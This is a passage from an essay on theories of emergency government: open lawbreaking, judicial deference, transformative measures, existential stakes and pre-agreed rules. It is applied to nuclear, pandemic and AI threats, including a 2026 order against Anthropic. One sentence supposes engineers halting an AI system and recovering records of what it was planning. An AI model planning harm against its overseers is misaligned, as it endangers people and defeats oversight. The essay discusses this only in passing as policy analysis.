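The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons fails several of Rossiter's tests. The president alone decides when to use it, the authority has no end date, and no legislature can vote in seven minutes. The tests are much more useful for the weeks after an attack, when survivors would need rationing, courts and eventually an election. Rossiter seems to have recognized this, since he wrote that martial law would not save anyone from an atomic attack but might be "the only glue available" for rebuilding afterward.

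### Breaking the law openly

Rossiter wanted a legal basis for every emergency act. In 2003 the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that it can be better for an official to break the law openly than for lawmakers or judges to stretch it to fit the worst crisis, because the stretched law can still be used in lesser ones. Under his proposal, an official may act unlawfully if she believes nothing else can prevent a calamity, provided she says publicly what she has done. The public, directly or through its representatives, then approves the act or holds her to account. She has a reason to hesitate because she can't know beforehand which it will do.

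Thomas Jefferson acted in much this spirit when he bought the Louisiana Territory in 1803, although he believed the Constitution gave him no power to do so. Quirk points out that Americans who disapproved could punish the president but could not return the land to Napoleon. Gross's proposal has the same limitation in any crisis, since the public often can't reverse the act for which it judges the official.

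Gross also relies on the public to judge soberly when it may be least able to. A frightened public may approve almost anything, especially when the victims are an unpopular minority. Voters re-elected Roosevelt in 1944, two years after he authorised the internment of Japanese Americans.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, claimed a legal power for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, as officials usually do. Under Gross's proposal, he would have announced that his authority over ordinary use of the models was doubtful and asked Congress to approve or condemn his decision. That would have been more honest and might have forced a proper debate.

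It might also have failed, because Anthropic withdrew the models only after Lutnick threatened it with penalties. An official who admits that his order is unlawful can't credibly threaten to prosecute a company for ignoring it. Open lawbreaking works best when officials can act on their own, but an AI shutdown will often need the developer's help.

### Should judges defer?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) compares two views of the American Constitution. On the strict view, its rules apply as firmly in an emergency as at any other time. On the accommodation view, which Posner and Vermeule prefer, judges should relax the rules during an emergency.

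Defenders of strictness often argue that each emergency permanently reduces liberty, like a ratchet, and that panic produces bad policy. Posner and Vermeule reply that Americans gained many liberties over two centuries despite repeated emergencies, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet. They also doubt that judges are immune to panic. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, their later book *Terror in the Balance* adds that the executive is on average more competent in security matters and that judges who intervene are unlikely to improve its decisions.

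In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argue that public opinion and elections restrain presidents far more than statutes do. A president who needs public support has to look trustworthy, so he may accept an independent investigation or appoint members of the other party even when no law requires it.

Posner's *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11* answers a criticism from Stephen Holmes, who argues that executives make better choices in a crisis when they are bound by rules. Holmes compares government to a hospital emergency room, where staff follow protocols because they are rushed and under stress. Like Elaine Scarry's argument about CPR, the comparison is weaker for threats that nobody has faced before. But some rules are useful against almost any threat, such as checking an alarm against an independent source, a step that a frightened leader may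 be especially likely to skip.

Hungary is a good test because its parliament deferred for most of six years. Politics did eventually limit Viktor Orbán, when voters removed him in 2026. Before then, his government used emergency decrees to cut the funding of political parties, including those trying to replace it. Posner and Vermeule could fairly answer that they had a richer and older democracy in mind. Even there, political limits depend on a fair election and a reasonably free press, and a leader with wide emergency powers can weaken both. Voters also can't correct a fatal mistake made in the first hour of a crisis.

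David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that a government can act under law throughout an emergency. He thinks this requires officials not only to follow legislation but also to give reasons, treat people as equals before the law, and submit to an independent body that can test their claims.

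Dyzenhaus is particularly worried about what he calls grey holes, where a prisoner has a hearing but the judge can't examine the evidence or order his release. He thinks these are worse than legal black holes, where a prisoner plainly has no rights, because grey holes make lawless power look lawful. If ordinary courts can't handle secret evidence, he wants legislatures to create bodies that can. One example is a British immigration tribunal where lawyers with security clearance can see the evidence and challenge it on a suspect's behalf.

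Vermeule replies that grey holes are unavoidable. Legislatures have to use vague words such as "reasonable" because they can't foresee events, and judges who fear being wrong about a bomb will read those words in the government's favor. Dyzenhaus knows that judges have a poor record in emergencies, but he takes it as a reason to design better institutions.

Canada's rulings on the 2022 blockades suggest that both men are partly right. Two courts held the cabinet to the terms of the Emergencies Act, which a thoroughly deferential judge would not have done. But the appeal ruling came almost four years after the blockades. Dyzenhaus has the stronger case when a crisis lasts weeks, because a special tribunal could start work within days. When a decision must be made in minutes, legality would have to come from rules and legal advice that officials had prepared beforehand.

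### Emergency powers for good

All these theorists treat emergency power mainly as a way to survive a crisis. In *Emergency Powers for Good* (2024), the Berkeley law professors Chachko and Linos ask whether a government may also use it to change society for the better. Under the usual standard, emergency measures must be necessary for restoring the previous state of affairs and proportionate to that goal. Chachko and Linos argue that governments already ignore this standard. After Covid-19, for example, the European Union used its emergency clause for a stimulus programme that almost doubled its budget and moved large sums from richer to poorer members.

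Chachko and Linos would accept such "transformative" measures on four conditions. The measure must follow a severe crisis, the procedure must be open and time-limited, political support must be broad, and the measure must not fall unfairly on vulnerable groups. They confine the argument to stable democracies with strong courts. By their standard, Donald Trump's border wall and Joe Biden's student debt plan fail because they lacked support from the other party. The EU programme and George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the American car industry pass.

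Schmidt and Kimbrell reject the idea entirely in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They work for Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to restrict emergency powers. They argue that a crisis creates an illusion of consensus, because people rally behind their leaders and opponents keep quiet for fear of looking disloyal, and that the resulting changes outlast the mood that produced them. If support really is broad, they argue, the legislature can pass a law.

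The critics are right about Bush's rescue of the car industry. The Senate had already voted down a rescue, and the money he used was meant for financial institutions. As Schmidt and Kimbrell argue, a departing president who sides with the opposition's leaders against his own party has not found a broad consensus. The EU programme is a better example, since all 27 member states had to approve the borrowing under their own constitutional rules. But the approvals took until May 2021, so even the most convincing case of consensus looks much like ordinary lawmaking.

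The idea still has some merit. Posner argues in *Emergencies and political change* that emergencies have often freed countries from a stagnant status quo. Even Rossiter, who held that emergency measures should not be permanent, made an exception for Lincoln's emancipation of slaves, provided that the people or their representatives approved it later. A country that narrowly escaped an engineered virus might need permanent laboratory controls that it would never have accepted before.

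But it would also be unusually willing to accept permanent surveillance of everybody. Broad support is least useful as a safeguard when a government can most easily get it. A second vote a year later would show whether the consensus was real, and the measure would lapse if the vote failed. France's experience suggests holding that vote after the emergency has ended, so that nobody can make the new law a condition of ending the emergency.

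### When the stakes seem unlimited

A leader who believes that humanity's survival is at stake can make an argument for unchecked power that would have startled Rossiter. In a 2003 essay, Nick Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. He was not writing about emergency powers, but if the future is worth that much, spending an hour consulting a judge, allowing a free press or holding an election may seem not worth the risk.

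Porter and Gibbons raise a similar concern about democracy in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They start from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also care greatly about existential risk, and that democracy may not always be the best way to reduce it.

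That may be so, but it is at least as doubtful that any alternative would do better. Autocrats can act quickly, but they also punish people who bring bad news, including early warnings. The little evidence available, such as Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of natural disasters, does not support the idea that more executive power saves more lives.

A more direct reply is that permanent tyranny belongs on the same scale as extinction, as it does under Bostrom's definition. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also counts a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as an existential catastrophe. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the world had only one country, because a dictatorship would then have no free neighbours to compete with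 or copy.

Caplan's figures are guesses, as he says himself. Still, the reply has a useful consequence, which some invented numbers can show. Suppose that one alarm in eleven is real. Requiring a second official's consent slows the response, so that it fails 1% more often when the threat is real. That adds about 0.09% to the risk of extinction at each alarm:

1/11 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0009

Suppose also that the rule cuts the chance of the leader using an alarm to make himself a permanent tyrant from 0.5% to 0.1%. The rule then prevents over four times as much catastrophic risk as it adds. If extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, the comparison comes out the same however valuable the future is. False alarms also count in favour of the rule, because a leader can abuse a false alarm as easily as a real one.

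However, the result depends heavily on how many of those seizures of power become permanent and worldwide. Most dictatorships end, and most govern only one country. If only one in ten became permanent and worldwide, the rule would prevent just 0.04% and would no longer be justified on these terms. Anyone who treats the stakes as unlimited would then have to accept a high chance of ordinary dictatorship, and the imprisonment that comes with it, as negligible.

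That conclusion is a good reason to distrust the method. Any leader can claim that the future of humanity depends on his next order, and making the claim bigger doesn't make it more likely to be true. If legislators let a tiny probability of an enormous loss override every check, whoever describes the most frightening threat will win. They should instead consider how likely the threat is to be real and how much a particular check would delay the response. Caplan's argument also suggests that emergency powers covering the whole world need the strictest limits.

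### Slate's paradox

Gross and many others rely on the public to approve an emergency measure afterwards. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that this assumes everyone has seen the crisis. If a government acts on a forecast and prevents the crisis, it leaves no visible evidence that the measure was needed, and the public sees only the rules it broke.

Rome had a harmless version of this problem when it appointed dictators to drive a nail as a ritual against plague. If the plague stayed away, nobody could show that the nail had made no difference.

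Slate argues that a government can act legitimately on foresight, and he builds his theory on the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. On this theory, the government's legitimacy has to come from what it could reasonably foresee when it acted, since what happens afterwards may prove nothing.

The Talmud's story of the fall of Jerusalem shows why that is hard. A man named Bar Kamtza, angry at the rabbis, persuades the Roman emperor to test the Jews' loyalty by sending an animal for sacrifice. On the way he gives it a small blemish, so that religious law forbids the priests to offer it. The rabbis consider offering it anyway to keep the peace, but one of them, Zechariah ben Avkolas, objects that people will conclude blemished animals are acceptable. They then consider killing Bar Kamtza before he can report the refusal, but Zechariah objects again. The rabbis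 do neither, and Rome destroys the Temple.

Rabbi Yohanan later blames the disaster on Zechariah's scruples. But if the rabbis had prevented the war by offering the animal, they would have seemed to break a sacred law for nothing. Zechariah's fear of setting a precedent was also reasonable. The story suggests a fairly good answer to this dilemma, because the two proposals were so different. The priests could have offered one blemished animal and explained why, which would have done little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but killing a man on a forecast would have been much harder to justify.

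Foresight is therefore a better basis for mild, reversible measures than for drastic ones. It also needs a test that doesn't require the catastrophe to happen. One possible test is to look at places where nobody acted. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Countries without mass vaccination had no epidemic either, so the forecast was wrong and the vaccine had not prevented an epidemic. This comparison is impossible when one government's action protects the whole world.

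Legislators can also check a forecaster's record on smaller events. Suppose a warning office gives each of 50 unrelated dangers a 10% chance of occurring. If its estimates were right, about five should occur, and the chance of none occurring would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. If none did occur, that would strongly suggest the office had exaggerated. Skill at predicting floods may not carry over to engineered viruses, but a record of exaggeration is still worth knowing about.

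Successful prevention sometimes leaves evidence. Police who stop a bioterrorist may find the virus in his freezer, and engineers who halt an AI system may recover records of what it was planning. The paradox is most troublesome for measures that prevent a danger from taking shape, such as a ban on a line of research. But these measures can usually wait until a legislature has examined the forecast and voted.

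### Rules that citizens would accept in advance

Even if events can't always show whether an emergency measure was right, people might agree on the rules beforehand. Stefan Voigt asks which emergency rules citizens would accept if they knew the history of Article 48, the internment of Japanese Americans and Guantánamo, but not how they themselves would fare under the rules. He follows the economist James Buchanan, who held that a constitution is legitimate if everyone living under it could have agreed to it.

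Voigt doubts the usual reasons for emergency powers. He argues that legislatures can move fast when they must. Congress passed the 300-page Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and many parliaments arranged to meet online during the pandemic. He also does not accept that constitutions are too old to deal with new threats, since the average constitution lasts less than 20 years and drafters get regular chances to update it.

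His own reason is that people overreact. After a terrible attack, voters demand that the government act immediately, and politicians who want to be re-elected comply. Sensible citizens would therefore bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Ackerman wanted emergency rules partly to reassure the public that the government was acting, whereas Voigt wants them mainly to stop it from doing something foolish.

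He would therefore require several institutions to agree to a declaration of emergency, perhaps including a court or an expert body. He thinks this requirement matters more than a precise list of triggers. Governments would gain few extra powers, emergency measures would lapse when the emergency ended, and courts could review everything. He suggests that new laws go through several readings, with a minimum time between them.

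These are sensible rules for terrorism, but Voigt dismisses the need for speed too easily. Forty-five days is fast for passing a 300-page statute, but a missile or a spreading virus requires a much quicker response. The citizens he describes also learn from past emergencies, none of which ended in extinction, so they might overreact to a bombing and still do far too little about a danger that has never killed anyone.

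An existential threat may also change which powers people would accept in advance. Voigt imagines the police detaining 800 Muslims to find one terrorist, and argues that members of a minority would never consent in advance to such a power. He is surely right about an ordinary attack. But if, to use invented numbers, the minority had four million members and detaining 800 of them for a week would lower the chance of a virus killing everyone by one in 1,000, each member would face a one in 5,000 chance of detention in exchange for a one in 1,000 reduction in their risk of death.

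Many might accept that bargain, but only if they trusted both numbers and believed that the detentions would end after a week. Voigt also warns that communities alienated by repression may stop talking to the police, so the detentions could make it harder to find the one person the police needed. The members would be wise to insist on release after seven days unless a judge found evidence against the individual, compensation for everyone held by mistake, and a ban on choosing detainees by religion alone.
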